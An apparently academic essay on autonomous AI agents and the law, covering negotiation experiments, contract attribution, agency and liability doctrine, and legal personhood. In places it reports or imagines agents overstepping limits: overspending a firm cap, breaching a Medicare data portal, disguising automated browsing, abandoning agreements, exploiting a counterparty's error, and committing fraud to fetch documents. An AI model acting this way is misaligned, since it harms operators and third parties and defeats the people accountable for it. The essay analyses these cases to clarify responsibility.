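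Singh would presumably say that agents that reason for themselves still belong to a society of stakeholders, because people remain accountable for them. Lee and colleagues would call it a society of agents if it also met the other conditions. These views are compatible because Singh's concerns who is accountable for what happens, while Lee and colleagues' concerns what explains it.

Lee and colleagues' distinction is less clear than the trading example suggests, because rigid programs can also produce results that nobody intended. If one shop's program always charges 1% less than a rival, and the rival's program charges 5% more than the first shop, each full cycle raises prices by about 4%. Neither shop wanted this increase, but it follows entirely from their rules. With agents that run on language models, one can ask how much of the result still follows from people's choices.

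### What the operator's settings explain

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. The agents' instructions stated how patient each side was, and these figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gains.

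Economic theory predicts that patience matters. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two people take turns making offers and know everything about each other. The first to make an offer gets this share:

$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are what a euro in the next round is worth now to the first and second person. If both values are 0.9, the first person gets 53%. If the first person's value rises to 0.95, their share rises to 69%.

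An operator can instruct her agent to bargain as if it were more patient than she is. Liang and Xu call the agent's level of patience "strategic patience" and her real cost of waiting "economic patience". The agent then serves her real preferences by acting on one she doesn't have. In their experiment, the best level of strategic patience depended on the agent's role and model. Both sides knew each other's levels, whereas a real counterparty, such as a hotel, would have no reason to believe the level her agent claimed.

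The choice of model mattered too. When both agents used models from the same company, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. An operator who picks a model because it is cheap may not realise that she is also picking a bargaining style. That style presumably comes from how the company trained the model, so the agent didn't choose it, even though the operator didn't intend it. Even a result that surprises every operator is therefore weak evidence that the agents govern themselves.

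The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint gain, before counting losses from delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, and under the experiment's assumptions this delay wasted 21% to 34% of the possible gain. Liang and Xu treat those losses as a stress test, and real agents could probably exchange three offers in minutes. A more serious problem is that the weakest group of models accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

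### Does delegation help everyone at the table?

*Choose Your Agent* measured joint results as well as people's preference for an adviser. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. They played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a delegate made moves that the player could not veto. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

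The table compares each group's gain, as a percentage of the largest possible gain, with the 53.7% average for groups that had no AI.

| Help available | Change in joint gain (percentage points) | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. Only the delegate seems to have helped, and the evidence for that is fairly weak. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time in a single comparison, or 10% after correcting for the three comparisons made. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so people weren't randomly assigned to have access to AI. The true benefit may well be smaller than estimated, because people delegated only about half of their offers, yet the estimate for groups with a delegate is about 62%, above the 59.5% that agents achieved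 in simulation when they played all three seats.

Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, and they made the trade smaller more often than larger. The lost gain counts as a failure in the scoring, but some players may have preferred a modest, even swap.

One person's delegation might also benefit the others. In games where delegates were available, players who never delegated an offer gained 22% more than players in groups without AI. This too could be chance, and better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand. Similar players had no such advantage in the adviser games, although those games had about as many successful AI-assisted offers.

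Agents on both sides also have to keep their agreements. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents buy from a shared stock of resources for their own private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before buying. If together they bought more than the stock, both got nothing, so each depended on the other's restraint even though neither controlled the other.

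The main experiment covered 720 four-round games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The agents did much better when they could exchange messages. When their goals conflicted most, they earned 63% of the best joint reward with messages and 18% without. When their goals were fully compatible, they earned 87% with messages and 57% without. Each model had already solved the same problems alone when it had all the information, so the remaining shortfall came from difficulty working together.

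The agents overdrew the stock in 15.7% of rounds, and an AI judge found that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 42% of those. Some agents ignored a split they had proposed themselves. Others switched to a plan that would have earned them more, which may look like loyalty to an operator but left both sides with nothing. Showing both agents all the projects at the start raised joint rewards from 80% to 85% for one pair of models, but agents abandoned agreements almost as often (14% of rounds instead of 15%). Better information therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make agents keep their agreements. Yao and colleagues didn't test people or the companies' strongest models, which might do better.

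### A new kind of autonomy, or a harder errand?

Bargaining is a harder setting for an agent and gives it more to decide, but the decisions are mostly about means, so its discretion is still executive autonomy. The operator's agent chooses its offers, timing and arguments to get a room for under 150 euros. The operator can't write these steps down in advance because they depend on the hotel's replies. A chess program also has to respond to moves its programmer couldn't foresee, and nobody thinks it acquires goals of its own when it faces an opponent.

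The best case for something more than discretion is an offer the operator has never considered. Suppose the hotel's agent proposes 90 euros a night if she stays through the weekend. Her agent must decide what her weekend is worth, which comes close to choosing her goals for her. But if discretion covers only the decisions she has delegated, this decision probably falls outside it, and a faithful agent would ask her. An agent that accepted because it wanted her to stay for its own reasons would have goal autonomy, but it could have that without bargaining with anyone.

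Independence from the other side is a separate property that is useful to measure, but it reflects the operator's position more than how far the agent governs itself. By that measure, the same agent with the same instructions would count as less autonomous during a trade fair, when only one hotel has rooms left, than in a quiet week.

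## Does an agent's autonomy change who is bound or liable?

An agent that bargains for its operator can commit her to a price she hasn't seen. Suppose she tells her booking agent to pay no more than 400 euros, and it pays 450 for a non-refundable ticket. The fare is normal for the route, and the airline didn't know about her limit. Either she pays 50 euros more than she allowed, the airline loses a sale it made in good faith, or the company that built the agent covers the extra 50 euros.

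### Agreeing to terms nobody read

A contract ordinarily requires two parties who agree on its terms and intend it to have legal force. Chopra and White explain why this requirement is hard to apply when a software agent makes the deal. The agent isn't a legal person, so the only possible parties are the operator and the airline. But the operator didn't know about the 450-euro fare when her agent accepted it, so it's hard to say that she agreed to it or meant to pay it.

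People have long made contracts through machines. Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive Automata and the Law*, cites a 1901 work on vending machines as the classic Italian reference on the subject. A vending machine is an easy case because its owner sets the price and the buyer accepts it by putting in a coin. The case is harder for a booking agent, which accepts a price that its operator never chose and may not have foreseen.

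### The agent as a tool

Most legislation treats a program as its operator's tool, so whatever the program does counts as her act, whether or not she intended or predicted it. On this view, the operator owes the airline 450 euros. If a fault made the agent pay 4,500 euros for the same seat, she would owe the full 4,500, unless a court added a requirement of reasonableness. Chopra and White think she could often recover such a loss from the agent's designer, under their contract or product liability law.

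The rule is stricter than the one for human agents, who usually can't bind a principal to something outside their authority. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. An unforeseen malfunction doesn't release the user, whereas an employer can escape liability for an employee on a "frolic" of their own. Treating software as a tool therefore gives it more power to bind its operator than a human agent would have.

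The tool approach gives operators a good reason to check that their agents work properly, and it lets airlines sell tickets without investigating who set which limit. But it deals poorly with obvious errors. Balke and Eymann (2008) point out in *The Conclusion of Contracts by Software Agents* that a seller who realises an agent has gone wrong could take advantage of the error and still hold the operator to the contract.

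Sartor objects instead that the approach misdescribes what happens. Someone who sends a fax has already chosen its contents, but an operator uses an agent to avoid choosing them herself. Suppose an agent enters an electronic marketplace, buys shares and resells them a second later. Under Italian law, a contract is complete when the acceptance reaches the person who made the offer. If the agent were only a means of communication, it couldn't resell the shares until the acceptance had reached its operator or her computer. It makes more sense to let the agent receive the acceptance for her, as a human representative would.

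### A general intention to be bound

Perhaps the operator didn't need to agree to this particular fare, because she had agreed in general to be bound by what her agent did. Chopra and White discuss two existing doctrines that could support this argument.

One is the unilateral offer, which is made to the whole world and which anyone can accept by meeting its terms, as in a company's prize competition. The operator would be offering to honour the contracts her agent makes, and the airline would accept by dealing with the agent. This fits a shop's website better than a traveller, who doesn't usually make offers to the world.

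The other doctrine is the objective theory of intention, which dominates in the United States. Under it, a person has agreed if the other side had good reason to think so, whatever she privately thought. Both doctrines bind the operator to the 450-euro ticket, since an airline can reasonably believe that a traveller would pay a normal fare, but neither would bind her to pay 4,500 euros for it.

Chopra and White report the objection that nobody can assent to contracts she doesn't know about and can't predict. They reply that autonomy and unpredictability are different. A good employee makes decisions the employer never hears about, but stays within known limits and behaves much as expected. An agent can do the same, so these doctrines stop applying only when it behaves erratically.

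This distinction is useful, but the operator and the airline could disagree about whether the 450-euro ticket was an "erratic" purchase. The operator might well call it erratic because she had set a limit, while the airline saw an ordinary sale. The airline's view prevails because both doctrines protect its reasonable beliefs.

Sartor bases the obligation on delegation. The operator didn't want this contract in particular, but she wanted the agent to make such decisions for her and let others see that. *Law and Software Agents* describes a cruder argument for the same conclusion, that whoever assents to the means also assents to the consequences. That principle is too broad, because someone who hires a driver hasn't assented to a crash. Sartor's argument is better because a delegation binds the operator only while the agent reasonably appears to be acting within the task she gave it, as it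 did when it bought a normal ticket.

### The agent as a representative

Chopra and White's more radical proposal is to apply the law of agency itself. A software agent would bind its operator whenever it had authority, without becoming a legal person. The *Restatement* distinguishes two kinds of authority.

An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. A booking agent given a firm limit of 400 euros has no actual authority to pay 450, but it might if the principal had written "around 400". *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares such implied authority to the value alignment problem in computer science, because both involve acting well on incomplete instructions.

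Apparent authority depends on what the third party reasonably believes because of something the principal did. DeMott illustrates this with two American cases.

In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company hired singers to perform beside its recordings to show how accurate the recordings were. The company's agent was allowed to offer only fees that depended on a recital bringing in money, but promised the singers unconditional payment. The company had to pay because unconditional fees were standard in the music business and the singers had no reason to suspect a private restriction. An airline is in much the same position when it deals with a software agent whose spending a traveller has secretly limited to 400 euros.

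In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man ordered old railway cars and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36, which bounced. The seller sued a company that had given the man an email address. The court held that an address at a company's domain doesn't give its holder authority to buy on the company's behalf, because otherwise a night watchman with an address could bind the company to the same contracts as its president could.

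So the airline must rely on something the operator herself did. If she saved her card in her airline account and gave the agent access, she probably gave it apparent authority to buy ordinary tickets. If the agent merely wrote to the airline from her email address, the case is closer to the one about the railway cars.

Apparent authority can also outlast the operator's actual permission. An airline that sold tickets to her through the agent all spring may have no way of knowing that the agent's authorisation ran out in June. A purchase in July could therefore bind her, even though Ferreira would call the agent autonomous by then.

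If the agent has neither kind of authority, the contract doesn't bind her. The airline could sue a human agent for claiming authority they lacked, but it can't sue a program. Chopra and White don't think this is much of a loss, because people rarely rely on that right.

The table compares the approaches, assuming that the operator has given the agent access to her airline account.

| Approach | Agent pays €450 for a normal ticket | Agent pays €4,500 for the same ticket |
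|---|---|---|
| Tool | Binds her | Binds her, unless a court requires reasonableness |
| Unilateral offer or objective intention | Binds her | Probably doesn't bind her |
| Delegation (Sartor) | Binds her | Probably doesn't, if the airline should have seen the error |
| Representative | Binds her through apparent authority | Doesn't bind her |

All the approaches make the operator pay for the ordinary ticket. Under autonomy as fidelity, an agent that breaks a firm limit wasn't autonomous when it did so, but its operator still has to pay. The approaches differ only over the absurd fare, where the outcome depends on how strange the transaction looked to the airline.

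### What a legal agent owes its principal

Agency law also governs the relationship between agent and principal, where the comparison with software is weakest. Human agents owe their principals duties of loyalty and care, as NYU Law's *AI and agency law* sets out. A human travel agent who ignored a 400-euro limit would have disobeyed a lawful instruction and might owe the client the 50 euros overspent, whereas the program has no assets and owes the client nothing.

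Balke and Eymann consider this a serious objection. They add that a human agent has to accept the role, which a program can't do in any ordinary sense. One proposal is to apply only the external half of agency law, which covers third parties. Balke and Eymann object that the operator would then have obligations to the airline but no claim against the agent that created them.

She may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, but it is harder to say what that company owes her. If the agent paid 450 euros because of a bug, ordinary contract and consumer law might be enough. If it did so because the designer earns a commission from the airline, the complaint is about loyalty, and few software licences include a duty of loyalty. Kolt counts loyalty among the main problems that AI agents raise, along with their discretion and the information they have that their users don't.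 *AI Agents and the Law* argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and disclosure. It seems sensible to place these duties on the supplier, which can perform them and pay compensation if it breaches them.

### The rules on automated contracts

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every American state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of it or reviewed its terms. DeMott notes that the official commentary describes an electronic agent as a machine and a tool of the person who uses it. But the commentary also anticipates programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and it leaves courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent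 accordingly.

The Act also lets people undo some mistakes. If a traveller types the wrong number of tickets on an airline's automated site, and the site gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel as long as she acts promptly and hasn't benefited from the purchase. The rule covers a person's own mistake in dealing with someone else's program, so it doesn't obviously help an operator whose own agent overspends.

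Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, courts can't refuse to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable to someone. It also leaves most other law on rights and obligations as it was, according to the text in the U.S. Code (2011). Courts therefore still need one of the theories above to decide whether the agent's action binds a person.

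UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations' trade-law commission, gives a fuller answer in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. The commission adopted the text in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to governments that December. It has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action in this order:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies.
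2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected result isn't by itself a reason to deny attribution.

The person who "used" the system is the one with the strongest link to the action. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For the 450-euro ticket, that person is plainly the operator, even though the agent runs on another company's computers.

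Countries can adopt an optional Article 8 on unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on an action if the person behind the system couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. An airline that sells a ticket at its normal price has no reason to think anything is wrong, so the operator must pay the 450 euros even if she couldn't have foreseen the purchase. She would have a much better case if the price were 4,500 euros.

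UNCITRAL avoided the word "autonomous" in its definition so as not to suggest that these systems have an "independent will". The same rules cover programs whether or not they always give the same answer, and an agent's degree of autonomy doesn't change who is bound.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Autonomy matters more when a legal rule depends on what someone knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) applied such a rule to a contract made through two programs.

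In April 2017 a fault cut off the supply of price data to Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, and a trading firm called B2C2 sold about 309 ether there for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether for when the program had too little information, and other traders' accounts bought at that price automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

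Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake. But under Singapore law, one side's mistake can undo a contract only if the other side knew of it or, in some cases, ought to have known. No human at B2C2 was watching when the programs traded. If the court looked only for knowledge at that moment, a firm that traded entirely through software could never be found to have knowingly taken advantage of a mistake.

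Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so each could do only what its programmer had set it to do. The majority therefore asked whether B2C2's programmer had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and had set out to profit from that mistake. They also counted anything the programmer learned between the programming and the trade, since a person might discover an error later and let the program run on. They found no such knowledge or scheme, so B2C2 won on the contract. One of the five judges dissented and would have allowed the reversal, because any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

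The majority's method works because the programmer had, in effect, made the decision in advance. It works less well for an agent that runs on a language model. Suppose an airline's sales agent notices that the traveller's agent has confused two currencies, and closes the sale before the traveller's agent can discover the mistake. Nobody at the airline knew about the mistake, and nobody had programmed the sales agent to exploit such errors. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* calls this the "Knowledge Issue" and asks whose mental state should count.

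Sartor thinks the information an agent holds should matter legally. In one example, a jeweller's agent offers a ring for 20 euros because its database lists it as gold-coated silver. The ring is solid gold, and the words "solid gold 18 K" are legible in the photograph. If a human clerk made this mistake, many legal systems would let the shop cancel, because the buyer should have noticed. Sartor thinks the shop should have the same right when its agent makes the mistake. Likewise, if a buyer feeds the agent false data, the shop should be able to claim deceit, even though the buyer deceived no human.

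A court can ask what information the agent held and how that information affected its choice, without deciding whether programs have minds. Records of the agent's messages and searches may show this fairly clearly, although a model's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence. The airline would then be responsible for what its sales agent had detected, as a company is responsible for what its sales staff know. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on state of mind to the Model Law but left the matter to judges.

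### When an agent causes harm

The airline chose to deal with the operator's agent, but agents can also harm people who never dealt with them. Sartor imagines an agent that sends another computer the message "price offered Euro 75". Nothing is wrong with the message, but the receiving system has a fault and crashes. There are three main ways to make someone pay for the damage.

**Vicarious liability** makes one person pay for another's wrong. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful. The rule doesn't directly apply to software, because a program isn't an employee and can't commit a legal wrong. Vicarious liability also depends on control. DeMott describes a case in which a sponsor paid a website's operator $8,000 but had no right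 to decide what the site published, and the court held that the sponsor wasn't vicariously liable for it.

Sartor would extend the idea to agents by analogy. Suppose one agent sends its 75-euro message in good faith, and another sends the same message because it has detected the fault and aims to cause the crash. If the law excused both owners, people could profit from agents that look for weaknesses in other systems. So the second owner should pay, even though that owner intended nothing. Again, what the agent detected and aimed at would affect its owner's liability without making the agent responsible.

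**Negligence** requires carelessness by a person or company. An operator might be negligent if she gave an agent her bank password and ignored its warnings, and a developer might be if it released the agent without testing its payments. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that omitting a precaution is careless when

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. If a spending cap costs a developer 10,000 euros to build and would remove a 5% risk of losses of 500,000, the expected loss is 25,000 euros, so the developer should have built it.

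The calculation needs a value for $P$, which is hard to estimate for behaviour nobody has seen before. Courts also generally limit negligence to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Sartor concludes that if users were liable only for careless supervision, in many cases, maybe most, nobody would pay for the damage their agents do.

**Product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, and in Europe the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly includes software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

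Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume one, provided the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

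But the directive covers only some kinds of loss, mainly death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data that isn't used for work. The operator could claim if a booking agent wiped her family photographs, but she couldn't recover the 50 euros, because that is a purely financial loss. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed that defence. The European Commission proposed another directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

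### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the alleged harm. Baker McKenzie reads the statute as rejecting the idea that an AI's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability.

The law prevents a developer from arguing that it isn't responsible because its agent acted by itself. It doesn't make anyone liable, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer can still argue, for example, that a reasonable company could not have foreseen what the agent would do. In a negligence case, that argument may protect a developer nearly as well as the prohibited one would have.

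Still, the statute rules out the bad defense that the agent acted on its own. Even if it did, the developer may have failed to test it properly, or the operator may have been wrong to give it her password. Similarly, someone who leaves a car on a hill without setting the handbrake can't escape liability just because nobody was driving when it rolled.

### Can an operator lend her agent her permission?

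An operator may be entitled to use a website without being entitled to send an agent there. In its lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon alleged that Perplexity's browser assistant entered password-protected parts of the site through customers' accounts, with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Amazon also alleged that the assistant disguised its activity as ordinary human browsing.

The district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case went on. According to Baker McKenzie, the court rejected, at least at that stage, the argument that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission. The Ninth Circuit later lifted the order, treating the assistant as the customer's tool.

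The same court had ruled for the website in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power collected information from Facebook accounts with their owners' consent, and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The judges reasoned that the owners' consent wasn't enough, just as a bank doesn't have to admit someone carrying a shotgun because a friend lent them the key to a safe-deposit box.

The two outcomes are easier to reconcile if we look at whose computer connected to the website. Power used its own computers, whereas in Perplexity's case the customer's browser contacted Amazon. This suggests that an assistant running entirely on its developer's servers might lose a case that Perplexity's won, even if both made the same choices with the same amount of supervision, so their autonomy would have little effect on the result.

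Calling the assistant a tool helped Perplexity but may not help the customer. If Amazon's conditions of use forbid automated shopping and she is the one visiting the site, she may be the one breaking them. The ruling also leaves Amazon free to enforce its rules in other ways, such as closing her account.

### Does autonomy leave a gap in responsibility?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". The argument runs roughly as follows:

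1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour well enough.
2. Nobody can sufficiently control or predict a machine that goes on learning from experience.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do.

For contracts, the reply is that the first premise is false. Article 7 attributes an agent's purchase to the person who used the agent, whether or not she could predict it. An employer is likewise liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was abroad at the time. Legal systems routinely hold people responsible for things they didn't control, usually because they chose to set those things in motion and benefit from them.

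Attributing an action to a person does not settle whether that person is liable. UNCITRAL treats attribution as a separate step that usually comes before deciding what, if anything, the person owes. If the rule that applies next is negligence, and nobody was careless, the victim bears the loss. Sartor's warning about careless supervision describes a gap of this sort, which arises when a fault-based rule is applied to an unpredictable machine. A legislature can close the gap by making someone liable without fault.

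Blame is harder to assign. Suppose a developer tested an agent thoroughly and an operator gave it sensible instructions, but the agent did serious damage that neither could have foreseen. A statute could require either to pay, but that wouldn't make either deserve blame. Matthias's first premise is much more plausible as a claim about blame than about liability. But storms and undetectable illnesses also cause harm that is nobody's fault, so the absence of a culprit may be less troubling than the argument implies, provided somebody compensates the victim.

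A breach in Australia shows how these questions can have different answers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't learn of it until September, Information Age reported that November in *Australia Plots AI Crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare Breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

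Tracing the agent to a company doesn't require a theory of machine responsibility. Whether the company would have to pay for a breach like this depends on familiar matters, such as whom the agent was working for, what its developer had done to contain it, and what the breach cost. If somebody knew about the breach earlier and gave the warning late, that is a separate human failure, however independently the agent acted.

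Criminal law is less well suited to autonomous agents. Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. If an agent breaks in when nobody told it to or expected it to, there may be no such person. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company knew enough, or rely on a different law, such as a duty to keep dangerous systems contained. Autonomy matters here because the more an agent works out for itself, the less likely it is that any human had the required intention.

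Sartor calls making users pay without fault harsh, because they would face unpredictable bills for events beyond their control. He suggests putting each kind of loss on whoever could have prevented or insured against it at the lowest cost. When a booking agent exceeds a firm spending limit, that is usually the developer, who can build a cap into the payment system once for all users. The operator can't inspect the code, and she already took the easiest precaution available to her when she told the agent to spend no more than 400 euros.

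## Does autonomy give an agent a claim to be a legal person?

A court can hold an operator or developer liable for what a software agent does without deciding whether the agent is a person. A legislature could also make the agent itself a legal person, with its own duties and property. Calverley argues that a machine with the right kind of autonomy would have a good claim to this status. Hexmoor and colleagues consider an agent autonomous if it faithfully carries out its operator's preferences, but that isn't the kind of autonomy Calverley's argument requires.

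### The errand and the birthday gift

Calverley starts from what legal rules are for. They guide people who act for reasons, so they work only on somebody who can take a rule into account before acting. He combines this with analytic functionalism, a theory on which a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in causing behaviour. A wish for coffee, for example, is whatever state sends someone to the kitchen if they believe there is coffee there. A machine could have such a state as well as a brain. The argument runs roughly as follows:

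1. The law applies to those who act intentionally and autonomously.
2. Whether someone does so depends on how their mental states work, not on what they are made of.
3. A machine could one day have states that work in the same way.
4. Therefore, there would be no principled reason to deny that such a machine could be a legal person.

Acting intentionally requires a desire for some outcome, a belief about what will bring it about, and an intention based on both. It also requires the skill to perform the action and an awareness of performing it. The philosopher Patricia Werhane objected that a computer system could appear to meet such conditions without being free, so Calverley adds autonomy as a further condition.

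Calverley thinks the law would attribute an agent's actions to the person in control if the agent follows its operator's preferences or bargains according to its operator's priorities. Only an agent that manages its own capabilities and desires resembles a responsible person.

Calverley illustrates this with two stories. In one, a man programs an agent to find some documents on the internet, gives it search criteria, and leaves it to work out the rest. To get into a computer, the agent falsely tells another agent that it has permission, or it avoids a fee by paying from a stranger's bank account. The man never told it not to. Calverley says the law would have little difficulty holding him responsible, since he set the events in motion.

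In the other story, the man only mentions that he would like to read a document. His "friend", a conscious machine, decides to get it for him as a birthday gift, out of friendliness and social convention. It then commits the same frauds. Calverley suggests that something "more human like" has happened. The machine wants to be a good friend and wants that wish to guide what it does, which is roughly what Frankfurt required of a self-governing person. The law could therefore address the machine directly, as it does people, by ruling out fraud as a way of being a good friend.

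Calverley calls the machine conscious, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It relies on a 1992 article by the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who suspected that judges and juries "would be rather impatient" with the objection that a machine only seems to have intentions. Nobody would credit a thermostat with beliefs, but people who dealt every day with much more complex machines might come to believe that those machines have them.

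This prediction about juries is plausible, but juries can be wrong. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, reports that people readily attribute emotions to machines that have eyes, voices or names, and agrees with those who call this the "android fallacy". The mistake would matter a great deal if personhood were meant to protect the machine for its own sake, but not much if personhood only let the machine hold property and pay damages, which companies do without feeling anything.

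### Does it matter whom an agent serves?

Calverley sets faithful agents aside because somebody else controls them. But human employees also carry out other people's preferences, and they are still persons. An employee who commits fraud while fetching documents for a manager is personally liable and could go to prison, even if the manager chose the task and the search terms. Deferring to somebody therefore doesn't explain why the program in the first story isn't a person or isn't responsible.

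Calverley could reply that the employee was able to refuse, but the program wasn't. That is a better distinction, though it concerns what an agent can do, not whom it serves. A travel agent who won't lie to get a client a bereavement fare may still book every flight exactly as the client likes. If a software agent could refuse for similar reasons, its faithful service the rest of the time wouldn't count against its claim to be a legal person.

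An entity doesn't need autonomy to be a legal person. A company with one owner, whose only director does whatever the owner says, can still sign contracts and appear in court. A newborn baby is a legal person too. Calverley argues only that autonomy and intentionality would be enough for legal personhood, so these examples don't refute that argument. But they mean that a legislature could make an unsophisticated agent a legal person if it found that useful.

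In other cases, autonomy hasn't been enough. Chesterman describes American lawsuits that sought to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, on the grounds that they were autonomous and self-aware. The courts acknowledged their intelligence but refused, reasoning that rights come with duties that a chimpanzee can't bear. Critics pointed out that infants and people in comas can't bear duties either. Under the courts' reasoning, an agent that could obey the law might have a stronger claim than a chimpanzee, but only because it could bear duties.

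Slavery is the most serious example. In a talk, Calverley (2007) discusses two cases. In *Somerset's Case* (1772), an English court freed a man whose owner had brought him from the American colonies, because English law didn't provide for slavery. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the US Supreme Court denied constitutional protection to a man from Missouri, based on its understanding of the Constitution's drafters. Calverley describes the ruling as a denial that Scott was a person under the Constitution, though strictly the Court held that he couldn't be a citizen, and nobody doubted that he was human. Calverley concludes that both cases would probably have gone the other way under different law.

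Neither court asked how far the man could govern himself. American slave states even prosecuted enslaved people for crimes while denying them the right to own property or marry. So a legal system can hold people responsible for their acts without giving them the rights that usually come with being a legal person.

The link between autonomy and personhood therefore fails as a description of the law, though it does better as a moral claim. Most people now think the law wronged Dred Scott, partly because he could run his own life and others wouldn't let him. But Scott could also suffer, and had a family and interests of his own, so his case doesn't show that autonomy alone would give a machine the same claim. Calverley seems to have recognised this. In the talk, he doubted that autonomy was a "knockout argument" for legal personhood, and said only that autonomy and intentionality together could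 probably keep a machine from being treated purely as property.

### Is the friend free of its designer?

Unlike the program, the friend acts without being asked and endorses its own wish to be a good friend. Acting without being asked is fairly easy to build. An assistant with a standing instruction to be helpful could fetch a document when it hears its user mention it, without having any attitude towards its own desires. Calverley's argument depends on the endorsement, but the gift is poor evidence of it, because a machine with only a strong drive to please would give it too. Evidence that the machine had noticed it was too eager to please and had tried to change would be more convincing.

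Presumably a designer built the machine to be friendly and to follow social conventions, including the one about birthdays. On Frankfurt's account, this doesn't affect whether the desire is the machine's own, while others think a designer's influence can make it less so. Calverley doesn't settle the question. In his example, the machine acts without a user's instruction but still under its designer's influence.

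The user in the birthday story has the best excuse, having only mentioned a document. A company that sells machines whose friendliness leads them to rob strangers for their owners has sold a dangerous product, whether or not the machines endorse that friendliness. Making the machine responsible wouldn't necessarily release the company, since an employer and an employee can both be liable for the same fraud. But if the machine owned nothing, the stranger would still have to recover the money from the company.

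### What American law requires of an artificial person

No legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Some governments have made gestures in that direction, such as Saudi Arabia, which in 2017 gave "citizenship" to a humanoid robot called Sophia. Chesterman calls this a publicity stunt and describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a silicone face. Attempts to gain recognition for AI systems under existing law have mostly failed. Patent applicants in Australia, Britain, the United States and elsewhere named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, but the authorities refused on the ground that only a natural person can be an inventor.

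American courts have long had to decide which other entities count as legal persons, and they have said almost nothing about autonomy. In 53 decisions since 1809, they considered 32 different conditions. These are some of them:

| What the court considered | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Whether a statute makes the entity a person | 47% |
| Whether the entity can sue and be sued | 40% |
| Whether a statute covers the entity by implication | 15% |
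| Whether the entity resembles a natural person | 6% |
| Whether the entity lacks autonomy | 2% |

In one of the 53 decisions (2 per cent), a lack of autonomy counted against the entity. The courts almost never considered intelligence or awareness. Some also considered whether the entity consisted of individual people, as a company does but a software agent doesn't.

A judge who decides whether an entity is a legal person by asking whether it can sue is reasoning in a circle, because the ability to sue is one of the main things that legal personality gives. The exception is when a statute already says whether the entity can sue. An agent's lawyer couldn't easily use this exception, since no statute lets an agent sue.

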